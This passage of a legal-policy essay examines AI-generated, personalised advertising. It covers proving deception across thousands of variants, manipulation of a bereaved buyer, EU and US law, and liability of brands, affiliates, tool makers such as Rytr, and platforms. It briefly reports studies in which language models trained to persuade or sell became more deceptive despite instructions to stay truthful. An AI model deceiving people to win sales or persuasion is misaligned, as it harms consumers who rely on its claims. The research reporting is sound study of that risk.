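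In *Moloch's Bargain* (2025), Batu El and James Zou tested something close to this by training small language models to win over simulated audiences. In the sales task, the training raised sales by 6.3% and deceptive marketing by 14.0%, even though the researchers had told the models to stay truthful. A language model played the customers, so the percentages may not hold for real shoppers, but the result supports Willis's view of the direction of the pressure.

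Willis calls deception "inevitable" under these conditions, which is fair only if both hold. False claims can be unprofitable when buyers return the cream or never order again, provided the software counts returns as well as clicks. A filter that rejects any mention of a disease would have removed variant C before anyone saw it. Willis proposes building constraints like this into what the software optimises, so her claim is best read as a warning about unconstrained systems.

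### Willis on why personalisation defeats proof

Most methods of proving deception start from a few identified ads, and Willis thinks personalisation undermines all of these methods. For example, an email in which a manager hopes customers will mistake a cream for a medicine is powerful evidence, but no such email exists if software picked the ad. Judges can't easily apply the reasonable-consumer standard either, because the ad was made for a narrow segment of the public, perhaps one that people can't make sense of.

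In Willis's view, copy tests fail because researchers cannot recruit people who resemble the real audience in the relevant ways or recreate the moment when that audience sees the ad. Someone awake at three in the morning with itching hands may read an ad differently from someone who answers a paid survey after lunch. A campaign may also have thousands of variants, and Willis believes that testing even a representative sample of them would not be feasible.

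Dickinson (2025), in *Consumer Rights and Algorithms*, is less alarmed, arguing that online scams have no special power to deceive but are newly efficient, since reaching one more victim costs almost nothing. The two positions are compatible, because the same lie may be no more convincing in a personalised ad but much harder to prove.

The objection about recruiting the right people is weaker than it looks, at least while a campaign is running. Meta and Google already sell advertisers "brand lift" studies, in which the platform withholds an ad from a random part of its intended audience and then asks both groups a short question. A platform could use the same method to ask whether the cream treats eczema, and it would reach the right people at roughly the right moment. But only the platform can run such a study, and a regulator who opens a case a year later is too late to request one.

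### Sampling a campaign

If a campaign shows 200,000 ad variants to 50 people each, it reaches 10 million people. A separate 400-person copy test for each variant would require 80 million participants, eight times as many people as saw the ads.

A random sample is much cheaper. Suppose investigators draw 400 variants at random and find that 40 of them are misleading. The estimated rate for the whole campaign, with its 95% margin of error, is

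$$0.10 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.10 \times 0.90}{400}} \approx 0.10 \pm 0.03.$$

Between 7% and 13% of the variants are therefore misleading, or 14,000 to 26,000 ads. At the central estimate, about a million people saw a misleading ad. The margin of error barely depends on the size of the campaign, so a sample of 400 ads would give nearly the same margin for two million variants.

Someone still has to decide which of the 400 ads are misleading. Testing each one separately would require 160,000 participants, presumably the scale Willis had in mind. But variants in a campaign often repeat the same messages. Four hundred face-cream ads may contain only fifteen or twenty distinct messages about skin, so investigators could test those and have trained reviewers sort the remaining ads. A language model could also review the scripts of all 200,000 variants, and investigators could check its accuracy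 against the 400 that people have reviewed.

To treat the result as proof, a court would have to accept, among other things, that the investigators drew the sample from a complete list of the ads that ran and weighted it properly. Getting a complete list depends on their access to the advertiser's or platform's records. In the example with three ads, a third of the variants were false but 98% of the views went to the false one, so a sample of variants would badly understate the harm. When traffic is uneven, investigators should sample views.

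The court would also need evidence that the reviewers are reliable. If they wrongly mark one honest ad in ten as misleading, they will rate 10% of an honest campaign's ads as misleading. At a minimum, two reviewers should classify each ad independently, without knowing what rate either side hopes for, and copy tests should confirm a sample of their decisions.

The hardest step is legal, because the court would be ruling against roughly 20,000 ads after examining 40. The US Supreme Court has both accepted and rejected this kind of inference. In *Tyson Foods v. Bouaphakeo* (2016), it let workers at a pork plant use averages from a sample to prove how long they spent putting on protective gear. In *Wal-Mart v. Dukes* (2011), it rejected what it called "Trial by Formula", a plan to calculate back pay for a huge class of women from a sample of their claims. An order to stop a misleading campaign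 looks more like *Tyson*, since it requires only a finding about the company's practice, while refunds for individual buyers look more like *Wal-Mart*.

Suppose a campaign reaches 10 million people, one in ten sees a misleading variant, and one in five of those misunderstands it. The advertiser could argue that only 2% of the campaign's viewers end up with a false belief, which is hardly a significant minority. But 2% is still 200,000 people, and the FTC looks at how the people who receive a message understand it. Under its 1983 statement, a company can't average a deceptive ad with its honest ones.

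### Testing customers instead of ads

Willis would examine what buyers believe rather than the ads themselves. She suggests that if a company's customers hold false beliefs about something material to the purchase, courts should presume that the company caused them. The company could rebut this by showing that the beliefs came from elsewhere. Alternatively, courts could treat profiting from customers' confusion as unfair, whoever caused it.

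Either change would make the number of ad variants irrelevant. An investigator could ask 400 buyers whether they think the cream treats eczema, without opening the ad archive. Either change would also give the company a reason to program its software to leave customers with accurate beliefs.

The presumption could burden honest sellers, because people also pick up false beliefs about products from friends, forums and other companies' ads. An honest seller of beetroot powder may have many customers who think beetroot cures high blood pressure, and under the presumption it would have to prove that it hadn't taught them this. A comparison group would make the presumption fairer. If 30% of a company's customers believe its cream treats eczema, and 8% of people who buy similar creams from other companies believe the same of theirs, the company would have to explain the difference. The unfairness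 version is harsher, because the seller would be liable even after proving that it did nothing to cause the mistake.

The European Commission's consultation raised the related idea of reversing the burden of proof where consumers face disproportionate difficulty. Osborne Clarke compares this to the EU's new product liability directive, which eases the burden in technically complex cases.

Luguri and Strahilevitz, in *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns*, assume that companies keep manipulative designs because private tests have shown that they make money. They argue that enforcers could run similar tests and apply a numerical cut-off to decide which designs are unlawful. This approach suits app screens that push people into subscriptions better than advertising claims, because an honest announcement that a cream is half price might also double sales.

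### How much tailoring adds

How often these problems arise depends partly on whether advertisers gain from writing different messages for different people. Strycharz and Duivenvoorde trace research on this question to a 2012 paper by Hirsh and colleagues, which found that matching a message to the reader's personality made it more effective.

The best-known evidence on purchases is *Psychological targeting as an effective approach to digital mass persuasion* (Sandra Matz and colleagues, 2017), which reported on Facebook campaigns that reached 3.5 million people. Ads that matched the audience's extraversion or openness to experience got up to 40% more clicks and up to 50% more purchases than ads that didn't. Critics pointed out that Facebook's software chose who saw each ad within each audience, so the groups may have differed in other ways that explain part of the gains.

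*The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (Matz et al., 2024) reports seven experiments with 1,788 people, on subjects ranging from consumer products to climate policy. ChatGPT's personalised messages had more influence than its generic ones, even when it was given only a single short prompt naming the targeted trait.

*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi et al., 2025) reports an experiment in which 900 people debated an issue online with either another person or GPT-4. Some opponents received basic facts about the participant, such as age, education and political affiliation. With those facts, GPT-4 raised the odds that the participant would move towards its side by 81% compared with a human opponent, with a confidence interval of 26% to 161%. Without them, it did about as well as a human. The 81% compares tailored GPT-4 with people, not with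 untailored GPT-4, although it is often quoted as proof that tailoring works.

Larger studies that directly compare tailored and generic messages find much smaller effects from tailoring. In *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (2024), Kobi Hackenburg and Helen Margetts showed 8,587 people political messages written by GPT-4. The tailored messages moved opinion by 4.83 percentage points and the generic ones by 6.20, a difference that chance could easily explain. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg and colleagues tested 19 models in conversations with 76,977 people in Britain about 707 political issues. Personalising the argument added 0.43 points on average. Training a model to persuade raised its effect by as much as 51%, and changing its instructions raised it by as much as 27%.

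These results suggest that tailoring adds little to a good generic message, at least in politics. It may add more in advertising, where people want different things from the same product and an ad about eczema is useless to someone who doesn't have it. In the study of ads written for particular personality traits, a language model roughly matched human copywriters, but both had tailored their ads, so the study doesn't show how much tailoring helps. Even a gain of half a percentage point is worthwhile when another variant costs almost nothing, since it amounts to 50,000 of every 10 million viewers.

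Hackenburg's larger study also supports Willis. The techniques that made the models most persuasive tended to make their statements less accurate. The most effective was to pack the conversation with factual claims, but more of those claims were then wrong. An advertiser who optimises only for persuasion can therefore expect more false claims, even if every viewer sees the same ad.

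## True but manipulative advertising

A tailored ad can exploit a person's vulnerability without telling her anything false. Suppose Ruth's husband died three weeks ago. At 11:40 one night, a video on her phone shows a silver ring with a tiny chamber for ashes. An AI-generated woman says that a Vermont workshop makes each ring by hand, that it costs $900, and that engraved rings cannot be returned. All of this is true, and a clear notice discloses that the video is an ad and the woman is AI-generated. Ruth orders the ring. The advertiser's software had inferred the death from her searches. It chose a low, slow voice because she watches longer when she hears one, and it chose the hour because she tends to buy late at night.

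The deception test is hard to apply here because Ruth probably has no belief, true or false, about why the voice is low.

### What makes an influence manipulative

Manipulation interferes with how Ruth makes up her mind, and it can do so while leaving all her options open and all her beliefs true. This distinguishes it from persuasion, coercion and deception. A seller who persuades her gives her reasons she can weigh, such as the price and the workmanship. A funeral home that refused to release the ashes until she bought a ring would be coercing her, because it would leave her no acceptable alternative. A seller who falsely told her that only two rings remained would be deceiving her.

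Scholars disagree about what that interference consists of. In *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019) define online manipulation as using information technology to covertly influence someone's decisions, by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how that person decides. They think manipulation can cost people money but does deeper harm to their autonomy, so Ruth could love the ring and still have been wronged.

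Other definitions of manipulation don't require secrecy. The philosopher Robert Noggle defines it as pushing someone's beliefs, desires or emotions away from what they ought to be, for example by making her want something she has no good reason to want. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls an influence manipulative to the extent that it fails to engage a person's capacity for reflection.

Calo (2014), in *Digital Market Manipulation*, focuses more on when the law should step in than on a definition. He starts from "market manipulation", a term that Jon Hanson and Douglas Kysar coined in 1999 for companies' use of predictable human biases, as when a shop charges $9.99 because buyers see it as closer to $9 than to $10. A salesperson can adapt her pitch to only one customer at a time, and she cannot change her face to win trust. Mass advertising reaches millions of people but treats them all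 alike. Software can reach millions and adapt to each person, which Calo calls "the systemization of the personal". He mentions a marketing study that advised companies to sell beauty products on Monday mornings, when women supposedly feel least attractive. A personalised system could look for the time of the week when each individual woman feels that way.

Calo argues that regulators should intervene only when a company uses this kind of personalisation and its interests clearly conflict with the customer's. He compares the seller to a buyer's agent in real estate, who knows how much the client can afford and earns more when the client pays more.

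Two variations on Ruth's ad show how these views differ. In the first, the company opens the ad by telling her that it knows she is bereaved and why it chose this voice and hour. In the second, the methods stay secret, but the ad promotes a hospice's free support group, which would help her.

| View | Secret methods, $900 ring | Explained methods, $900 ring | Secret methods, free support group |
|---|---|---|---|
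| Hidden influence (Susser and colleagues) | Manipulative | Not manipulative | Manipulative |
| Faulty belief, desire or emotion (Noggle) | Only if she has no good reason to want the ring | Same | Not manipulative |
| Bypassed reflection (Sunstein) | Manipulative | Less so | Manipulative |
| Personalisation plus conflicting interests (Calo) | Grounds to intervene if the sale is bad for her | Same | No grounds |

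A notice seems unlikely to be enough, because people in Clark and Lewandowsky's experiments were swayed by a video they knew to be fake. This suggests that secrecy isn't the whole problem. Few people would want a regulator to pursue the hospice, either. Calo's view gives the more sensible results for consumer law, although someone must still decide when a sale is bad for the buyer.

Klenk and Hancock (2019) reply to Susser and colleagues in *Autonomy and online manipulation*, arguing that whether manipulative technology reduces people's autonomy needs empirical testing. The legal tests mostly avoid this dispute because they depend on lost money or changed decisions, which enforcers can measure.

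### Unfairness under Section 5

The FTC set out the three conditions for unfairness in a 1980 policy statement: the injury must be substantial, consumers must not be reasonably able to avoid it, and the practice's benefits must not outweigh it. Congress wrote these conditions into the FTC Act in 1994.

The statement excludes trivial and speculative harm and, ordinarily, emotional harm, so the injury has to be financial. Ruth paid $900 for her ring, so she lost money only if it is worth less to her than that. Suppose the company ran a randomised test on bereaved viewers, in which the chosen voice and hour sold rings to 30 people in every 1,000, compared with 20 for an ordinary voice at noon. If half of the ten extra buyers regret the purchase, a campaign that reaches 100,000 bereaved people leaves 500 of them with an unwanted ring, at a total cost of $450,000. The FTC can treat small losses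 to many people as substantial, so this would probably be enough, but the agency would need evidence that the buyers regretted the purchase.

Shoppers can normally avoid a bad purchase by not making it, and the FTC does not second-guess their choices. It acts when a seller creates or exploits "an obstacle to the free exercise of consumer decisionmaking". The 1980 statement's examples include undue influence over highly susceptible buyers, such as cancer patients offered fraudulent cures. Grief could be an obstacle of this kind. But unlike those cures, the ring is real, and the company would point out that Ruth could have put the phone down and decided in the morning. The agency's best answer is that she could not guard against a method she knew nothing about, so secrecy matters here too, as evidence that she couldn't avoid the harm.

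Whether the benefits outweigh the harm depends on which benefits the FTC counts. Selling memorial rings plainly benefits some people, but it is fairer to compare this ad with the same ad run at noon in an ordinary voice, and count only what the extra buyers gained. Five of them are glad of their rings and got more value than they paid for, while the other five may each have lost most of $900. On these figures the FTC would have an arguable case, but the case would fail if a smaller share of the extra buyers regretted their purchase.

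The FTC's Funeral Rule, in force since 1984, protects grieving buyers by requiring funeral homes to give itemised prices and quote them over the telephone, and by barring them from insisting on a casket for a direct cremation. The agency knew that bereaved people bargain badly, so it regulated prices and terms but did not regulate the undertaker's manner. An unfairness case about Ruth's ad would have a better chance if it focused on the refusal of returns and used the voice and the hour as evidence of why buyers didn't stop to consider that term.

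Such a case would be novel and so unattractive to the present administration, even though the FTC invoked unfairness in 2024 against Rytr, a maker of AI writing software. Gillis, Stacy and colleagues (2025) also find in *Algorithmic UDAP*, a study of lending algorithms, that regulators have given little guidance on what counts as substantial or avoidable harm when software makes the decisions. State law may be more promising. Some states, including Connecticut and Illinois, still use an older federal test that also considers whether a practice is immoral, oppressive or unscrupulous, and a judge might well find it unscrupulous to time a sales pitch for when a widow is most distressed.

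### The abusive standard for financial products

Suppose the ad offers Ruth a $10,000 loan for funeral costs at 29% interest and clearly states the rate and total cost. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 prohibits "abusive" practices by providers of consumer financial products. Gillis and colleagues explain that a practice is abusive if it materially interferes with a consumer's ability to understand the terms. It is also abusive if it takes unreasonable advantage of her lack of understanding, her inability to protect her interests, or her reasonable reliance on the company to act in those interests.

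Ruth heard the loan terms, so the ad doesn't interfere with her understanding. It fits well within the prohibition on taking unreasonable advantage of her inability to protect her interests, and an enforcer would not have to prove substantial injury or weigh benefits, as the unfairness test requires. The lender would argue that a grieving person can still compare interest rates. If the voice belonged to a chatbot that called itself her "adviser", the enforcer could also argue that the lender took unreasonable advantage of her reliance on it.

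Of the American tests, Dodd-Frank's ban on abusive practices comes closest to prohibiting true but manipulative ads, but it covers few products. It applies to a loan for buying a ring, but not to the ring itself. Dodd-Frank also excludes the business of insurance, so state regulators would handle a funeral plan sold as insurance. Few state consumer statutes prohibit abusive practices, according to Gillis and colleagues.

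### Aggressive practices in Europe

Under Article 8 of the UCPD, a practice is aggressive if harassment, coercion or undue influence significantly impairs the average consumer's freedom of choice and is likely to lead her to a decision she would not otherwise make. The factors listed in Article 9 include timing and the trader's exploitation of a "specific misfortune or circumstance" that the trader knows about and that is grave enough to impair the consumer's judgement.

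These two factors describe Ruth's ad almost exactly. The company could dispute that it knew Ruth was a widow, since no employee may have known. It could hardly deny knowledge if it had bought an audience labelled "recently bereaved", but it would have a better defence if its software had found a cluster of late-night shoppers without identifying what they had in common.

The larger obstacle is that Article 9 only helps to decide whether there was undue influence. The directive defines undue influence as exploiting a position of power to apply pressure in a way that significantly limits the consumer's ability to make an informed decision. In a 2019 case about Orange Polska, a Polish telecoms company, customers had to sign contracts while the courier waited at the door. The EU's Court of Justice held that this was not aggressive in itself, but could be if, for example, the courier warned that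 any delay would mean worse terms.

The aggressive-practices rules probably don't reach the ad Ruth heard on her phone. A funeral director who tells a widow that a cheaper coffin would shame her husband has power over her and applies pressure, whereas Ruth can mute the ad's calm voice. Her lawyer could argue that knowing when and how someone is easiest to sell to is itself a position of power, but would still have to show that the advertiser pressured her.

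The general clause in Article 5 of the UCPD is a better route. It prohibits practices that fall short of professional diligence and are likely to materially distort the average consumer's behaviour, and it doesn't require pressure. For an ad aimed at bereaved people, the average consumer would be an average bereaved person. The company's own test would show that the method changes what such people do. But the directive defines material distortion as appreciably impairing the ability to make an *informed* decision, and the company would reply that Ruth had all the information she needed. It is unclear which argument would win.

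A regulator is in a stronger position than Ruth would be if she sued. The test figures show that the method caused at least ten of every 30 sales, which is good evidence of its effect on the group. On the same figures, the chance that it caused Ruth's own purchase is at least one in three, which may not satisfy a court that requires proof of causation on the balance of probabilities.

### The AI Act's ban

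Article 5 of the EU's AI Act prohibits two kinds of manipulative AI system. The ban has applied since February 2025, and violations carry fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover.

The first ban covers subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that materially distort people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The second covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. Both bans apply only if the system causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to.

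Ruth's ad might count as purposefully manipulative, because the company set its software to look for whatever voice and hour worked on her. But spending $900 on a ring is unlikely to count as significant harm unless it left her unable to pay her rent. The ban on exploiting vulnerabilities is even less likely to apply, because it covers only those due to age, disability or a social or economic situation, and grief is none of these. The Commission's 2025 guidelines on the ban exclude loneliness because anyone may feel lonely, and the same reasoning applies to mourning. The Act's preamble adds that common, lawful advertising practices are not in themselves harmful manipulation.

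The result would be different if a generated "friend" talked to an 84-year-old widow every night and gradually persuaded her to put her savings into a bad investment. The ban is meant for cases like this, where age is relevant and the harm is plain.

### What the Digital Fairness Act would change

The Commission's 2025 consultation on the Digital Fairness Act gave ads that exploit "personal problems, financial challenges or negative mental states" as an example of a problem practice, according to Lewis Silkin. Ruth's ad fits that description. The preferred option in the Commission's impact assessment also included a general ban on personalised ads that exploit consumers' vulnerabilities. But the proposal, which is not yet law, omits the ban, according to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog.

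Article 12 of the proposal treats personalised advertising more narrowly. It would bar companies from using profiling to target people they know with reasonable certainty to be minors, and from targeting ads using the special categories of data in EU privacy law, such as health, religion and sexual orientation. Bereavement is not on that list, but the Court of Justice reads the health category broadly. In 2024 it held that customers' online orders for pharmacy-only medicines are health data. Article 12 would therefore probably allow Ruth's ad if the software used a search for urns, but not if it used an order for sleeping tablets.

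Article 13 prohibits harmful personalised prices for anyone the trader knows with reasonable certainty to be a minor or vulnerable, including because of a grave misfortune. The company could not charge Ruth $1,100 because she is grieving, but it could still choose the ad's voice and timing that make her pay $900. The United States may make a similar distinction. The policy statement the FTC (2026) released for comment in August covers the use of personal data to set prices according to what each buyer will pay, but not the wording of ads.

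Article 10 prohibits online interfaces that are likely to "deceive or manipulate consumers", and a new blacklist prohibits ten specific designs outright, including fake notifications and repeated attempts to make people reverse a decision. The Commission could add to the list without new legislation, and it could fine companies up to 6% of worldwide turnover in the cases it enforces itself. The ban would cover the ring company's website and any sales chatbot on it. But a video in somebody else's news feed is probably not an interface that the advertiser designs or operates, so the ban may not cover the ad itself.

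### The case for a wider ban

In *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), an adviser to the civil-liberties network European Digital Rights, argues that exhaustion, loneliness, emotional distress or money trouble can make anyone temporarily vulnerable. In her view, existing law already covered many manipulative designs, but they spread because regulators had to prove unfairness case by case. This is a good reason to prefer specific bans to general tests, and the uncertain results for Ruth's ad support the same conclusion.

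Meineck (2026), in *Fünf Gründe, warum der Digital Fairness Act ein Schluffi-Gesetz ist*, a German commentary whose title calls the proposal a slacker's law, objects that advertisers could still sort people by whether they are poor, shop compulsively or think of themselves as losers. He would ban all tracking and profiling for advertising but let companies match ads to their surroundings, such as sports gear in a fitness app. The ring company could then advertise beside an article about cremation, where Ruth might see the ring, but the company wouldn't know when she was awake. In *EU's plan to tackle manipulative digital practices will benefit consumers* (2026), the European consumer organisation BEUC supports the Commission's text for its "clearer guardrails".

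Regulation would also protect companies that refuse to exploit people's biases, which, as Hanson and Kysar pointed out, can lose business to those that do. Without a law against it, a jeweller who won't advertise to widows at midnight can lose sales to competitors who do.

### The case against one

The main objection to a bare ban on "manipulative" advertising is that the term is vague. Scholars who have studied manipulation for years disagree about whether it has to be secret, so a small company could hardly check its ads against such a ban. Meineck's proposal avoids this problem because an inspector can find out whether a company used a profile, but it would also stop the hospice from using one to find Ruth.

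A joint industry letter, DIGITALEUROPE (2026), also questions the evidence, citing the Commission's own Regulatory Scrutiny Board as having found the evidence for the Act insufficiently robust. But the Board gave that opinion in 2024 on the review of existing law, before the Commission had drafted the Act. Still, tailoring produced only small gains in the larger persuasion experiments, and nobody has published a test like the ring company's imaginary one. If tailoring an ad's voice and timing makes it only slightly more persuasive, a ban would protect few people, though it would also place little burden on honest sellers.

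A ban could also be paternalistic, because Ruth is an adult who may have good reasons to want the ring and a ban assumes that she is too sad to buy jewellery. A jeweller who lowers his voice when a widow comes in is adapting to her grief, and most people would call that kindness. Calo answers that the jeweller cannot do this to a million people at once, but he concedes that scale does not settle which practices to prohibit, since a website that adapts to a visitor's poor eyesight is personalised too. The jeweller can also see that a widow is crying and tell her to come back next week, which would not serve the goal of software set to maximise sales.

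In the United States the objection has constitutional force. In *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down a Vermont law that kept drug companies from using records of each doctor's prescriptions to tailor their sales visits. The Court wrote that "the fear that speech might persuade provides no lawful basis for quieting it". The listeners in that case were doctors, and a state could argue that grieving people need more protection. But courts would probably strike down a general ban on tailoring truthful ads to a person's state of mind.

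A right to cancel would avoid most of these objections, because nobody would have to define manipulation or restrict what a seller may say. EU consumers already have 14 days to withdraw from most online purchases, but personalised goods such as an engraved ring are exempt. The FTC's cooling-off rule gives American buyers three business days to cancel a sale made at their home, but it doesn't cover online sales. Legislators could require sellers to wait a week before engraving, so that Ruth could change her mind during the day, though she would still be grieving. If buyers who saw the midnight version cancelled twice as often as the rest, the FTC would also have the proof of regret that an unfairness case needs.

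## Who answers for a synthetic ad: advertiser, affiliate, tool maker or platform

The ring company in Ruth's case ran its own campaign, but most ads pass through several hands. Suppose a face-cream brand hires an agency, and the agency recruits affiliates, independent marketers who earn a commission on each sale. One affiliate types a prompt into a video generator and gets a synthetic woman who falsely says the cream cleared her eczema in a week. He uploads the video to a social media platform, whose software rewrites the headline and shows the ad to people who have searched for eczema treatments. American law applies a different test to each party, mainly in how much that party must have known.

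### The brand and its agency

The brand is liable for the false claim even if nobody there knew about it. Under the FTC's Endorsement Guides, advertisers are responsible for misleading statements they make through endorsers, even when the endorser isn't liable, so the brand has little room to argue that the ad wasn't its own because it never saw the script. In 2011 the agency took this approach to Legacy Learning Systems, a Tennessee company that sold guitar lessons on DVD through affiliates who posed as ordinary buyers or independent reviewers. Legacy paid $250,000 and agreed to check its 50 highest-earning affiliates every month, plus a random sample of 50 others.

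Generated video makes that kind of checking much harder. Rosabella advertised for editors to make ten videos a day. If 50 affiliates each worked at that rate, the brand would have 15,000 videos a month to review. It could still give affiliates a fixed list of permitted claims and refuse to pay commission on sales from ads that make any other claim.

The brand's responsibility is less clear when the platform alters the ad. Suppose the brand uploaded "Calm skin at last" and the platform's software changed it to "Eczema gone in a week". If the brand had turned on the rewriting tool, the FTC would probably treat the new words as the brand's own. If the platform had enrolled the brand automatically, as Meta did with REI, the brand could fairly argue that it had made no claim about eczema, at least until someone told it what was running.

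An advertising agency is liable if it took an active part in making the ad and knew, or had reason to know, that the ad was deceptive. In 1978 a federal appeals court upheld a finding against the agency BBDO on this basis. Its commercials for a Chevron petrol additive showed a balloon on a car's exhaust pipe filling with black smoke before the car used the additive and with clear gas afterwards. An agency can usually rely on a client's laboratory results unless they have an obvious flaw. But an agency that generates a customer instead of filming one knows she is synthetic, so it cannot plead ignorance.

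The EU's UCPD defines a trader to include anyone acting on a trader's behalf, so its bans can apply directly to the agency and the affiliate. Separate rules govern the duty to label the woman as AI-generated, and they may place that duty on the brand in New York and on the agency in the EU.

### The affiliate and the people who pay him

The affiliate is the easiest person in the chain to hold liable because he invented both the woman in the ad and the false claim. But he may also be the hardest to find, particularly if he works abroad under an assumed name, so enforcers look at the companies between him and the brand.

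The leading American case is *FTC v. LeadClick Media* (2016). LeadClick ran a network of affiliates who promoted LeanSpa's weight-loss products on fake news sites, where invented reporters described tests that never took place. LeadClick didn't write the pages, but its staff knew about them, suggested changes to some and bought advertising space for them on genuine news sites. The appeals court held that a company is liable if it knows of a deception and either takes part in it directly or has the authority to control it. LeadClick had to pay $11.9 million.

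Under this test, a network that only tracks clicks and pays commissions may not be liable, but one that coaches affiliates on making a synthetic doctor convincing probably is. Humann's suit against Ambrosia depends on a similar question about the brand.

### The maker of the tool

The company that makes a video generator sells nothing to the ad's viewers and may not know what product the ad promotes. Section 5 does not generally ban helping someone else deceive. The FTC pursues suppliers under a doctrine called *means and instrumentalities*, which makes a company liable for giving others the means to mislead the public. In his 2024 dissent in the Rytr case, Ferguson, then a commissioner and now the FTC's chairman, traced the doctrine to *FTC v. Winsted Hosiery* (1922). Winsted sold underwear under labels that exaggerated its wool content. Retailers knew what they were buying, but shoppers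 did not, and the Supreme Court let the FTC act against the manufacturer.

The FTC tried to apply this doctrine to generative AI in its case against Rytr, which sells an AI writing assistant. According to Holyoak, another commissioner at the time, subscribers could choose among 43 kinds of text, including blog posts and product descriptions. One option produced testimonials and reviews.

In September 2024 the FTC alleged that Rytr's review generator added specific, often material details unrelated to what the user had typed. A subscriber who entered "face cream, very good" might, for example, get a paragraph about how the cream had soothed her eczema. The review would almost certainly be false for anyone who posted it. According to Hogan Lovells' *In rare move, FTC sets aside Rytr Order for burdening AI innovation*, some subscribers had generated tens of thousands of reviews, and the FTC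 saw hardly any legitimate use for the feature. It charged Rytr with providing the means to deceive and, separately, with an unfair practice.

The commissioners approved the case three to two, and Rytr withdrew the feature, according to Lekas, writing for the software trade association SIIA. Rytr settled without admitting or denying the allegations (MediaPost, *AI Company Rytr Enabled Users To Create Fake Reviews, FTC Charges*). During the comment period, SIIA asked the agency to withdraw the settlement, arguing in its *Letter to FTC on Rytr Order* (2024) that it extended liability to makers of multi-use tools not designed for deception. The FTC made the order final on 16 December 2024, barring Rytr for 20 years from selling any service for generating reviews or testimonials.

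In a dissent that Holyoak joined, Ferguson stressed that the FTC had not accused Rytr of making a misleading statement of its own. He thought the majority's theory would also condemn the makers of pencils, printers and word processors. Inside Privacy reports that he saw a First Amendment problem in regulating "the inputs of speech". Holyoak wrote separately that unfairness "requires proof – not speculation – of harm", and that saving a reviewer time was "a feature, not a bug". She also objected to using settlements to advance theories that courts might reject.

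On 22 December 2025 the FTC set the order aside with Rytr's consent. By then the commission had only two members, Ferguson and Mark Meador. President Trump's AI Action Plan had told the agency to review its past orders and seek to change or drop any that unduly burdened AI innovation, and this was its first action under the plan. Hogan Lovells calls the step rare, because in 25 years the FTC had reopened a decision on its own initiative only a handful of times, nearly always to modify it. The agency was still acting against fake reviews, and its staff sent the ten warning letters about them the same day.

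### Three grounds for holding a supplier liable

The FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* lists "at least three situations" in which a supplier can be liable for the means of deception:

- *Deceptive marketing material.* The supplier gives sellers deceptive material, and they use it on consumers. A manufacturer might, for example, supply shops with inflated list prices to advertise.
- *An inherently deceptive product.* The product or service is deceptive by nature. The FTC said that nobody can describe a product this way if it has a legitimate use that benefits consumers.
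- *Knowledge of the customer's plans.* The supplier knows, or has reason to know, that the particular customer will use the product to break Section 5.

The FTC concluded that the complaint against Rytr established no basis for liability. It said that Rytr had not created deceptive marketing material itself, because its customers used the tool and the complaint did not identify any false review that had been posted. In the agency's view, the review-writing feature was not inherently deceptive, since an honest customer could use it for a first draft and then correct the details. It also found that the records of heavy use did not show that Rytr knew, or should have known, that subscribers were publishing the reviews. The FTC rejected the unfairness charge because the complaint offered no evidence of injury and understated the feature's benefits.

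The criticism of the evidence is persuasive. A false review that stays on a subscriber's computer deceives nobody, and the FTC could have looked for copies on shopping sites before it sued. Substantial injury to consumers is also hard to show without a review that a consumer could have read.

The comparison with pencils is much weaker because a pencil doesn't supply the claim. If a customer types two words and the software replies that the cream healed her eczema, the software has supplied the false part, much as Winsted supplied the false label. The customer might correct it, but a service that sells speed gives her little reason to. The 2025 order also gives too little weight to the number of reviews. A subscriber who generates ten thousand reviews in a month is unlikely to be describing her own purchases. She might be a researcher or a shop owner testing the software, but the volume gave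 Rytr reason to ask.

The 2024 majority therefore had a plausible theory but little evidence in the record. A case with the same usage figures and a few hundred matching reviews on a shopping site would fit the knowledge ground, even on the present Commission's reading. The set-aside order shows how the present Commission reads Section 5, but it doesn't bind the courts, the states or a later Commission. Hogan Lovells expects that enforcement may shift towards the states.

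Under the 2025 approach, the maker of a general video generator is safe from liability unless it learns what a particular customer is doing. A seller of ready-made videos of doctors praising supplements is at greater risk because it supplies the deceptive material itself. A template called "happy customer" that asks for a product name and writes the customer's whole story falls between the two. Its maker would argue that a brand could enter a real customer's story, but that defence is hard to believe if the template has no field for one.

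Because liability depends on knowledge, tool makers may have a reason not to look at their customers' output. A "reason to know" standard reduces that incentive, but it is vague. In February 2024 the FTC asked whether its rule against impersonating governments and businesses should also cover companies, including AI platforms, that have reason to know someone is using their services for harmful impersonation. ArentFox Schiff's *FTC Seeks Comments on New Impersonation Regulation to Counter Deepfake AI* warned that it would be hard to predict how the agency would apply that standard.

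The FTC's current leadership prefers to pursue the person who uses an AI tool to deceive, rather than the tool's maker. Fox Rothschild's *FTC Dismissal of Settlement With AI Company Signals Shift in Enforcement Focus* (2026) quotes the agency's consumer-protection director, Christopher Mufarrige, as saying that condemning a technology because of potential misuse is "inconsistent with the law and ordered liberty". In a speech two days after the Rytr complaint, Ferguson (2024) named two kinds of AI advertising as matters for the FTC: deepfakes that falsely show someone endorsing a product, and generated videos that misrepresent how a product works. On that view, the brand and the affiliate would answer for the face-cream ad, but the maker of the video generator would not.

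### Platform immunity under Section 230

The platform knows far more about the ad than the maker of the video generator. It has the advertiser's payment details, the complaints and a record of who clicked. But it also has a defence that the others usually lack. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, passed in 1996, bars anyone from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided, even if the information is false and the service earned money from it.

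Section 230 does not protect a service that is responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing the content. In a 2008 case against the flat-sharing site Roommates.com, a federal appeals court interpreted this to mean that a site loses immunity if it materially contributes to what makes the content unlawful. The site had required users to state their sex, sexual orientation and whether they had children, and the plaintiffs said that this led to unlawful housing discrimination. LeadClick similarly lost its Section 230 defence because it had helped to develop the fake news pages.

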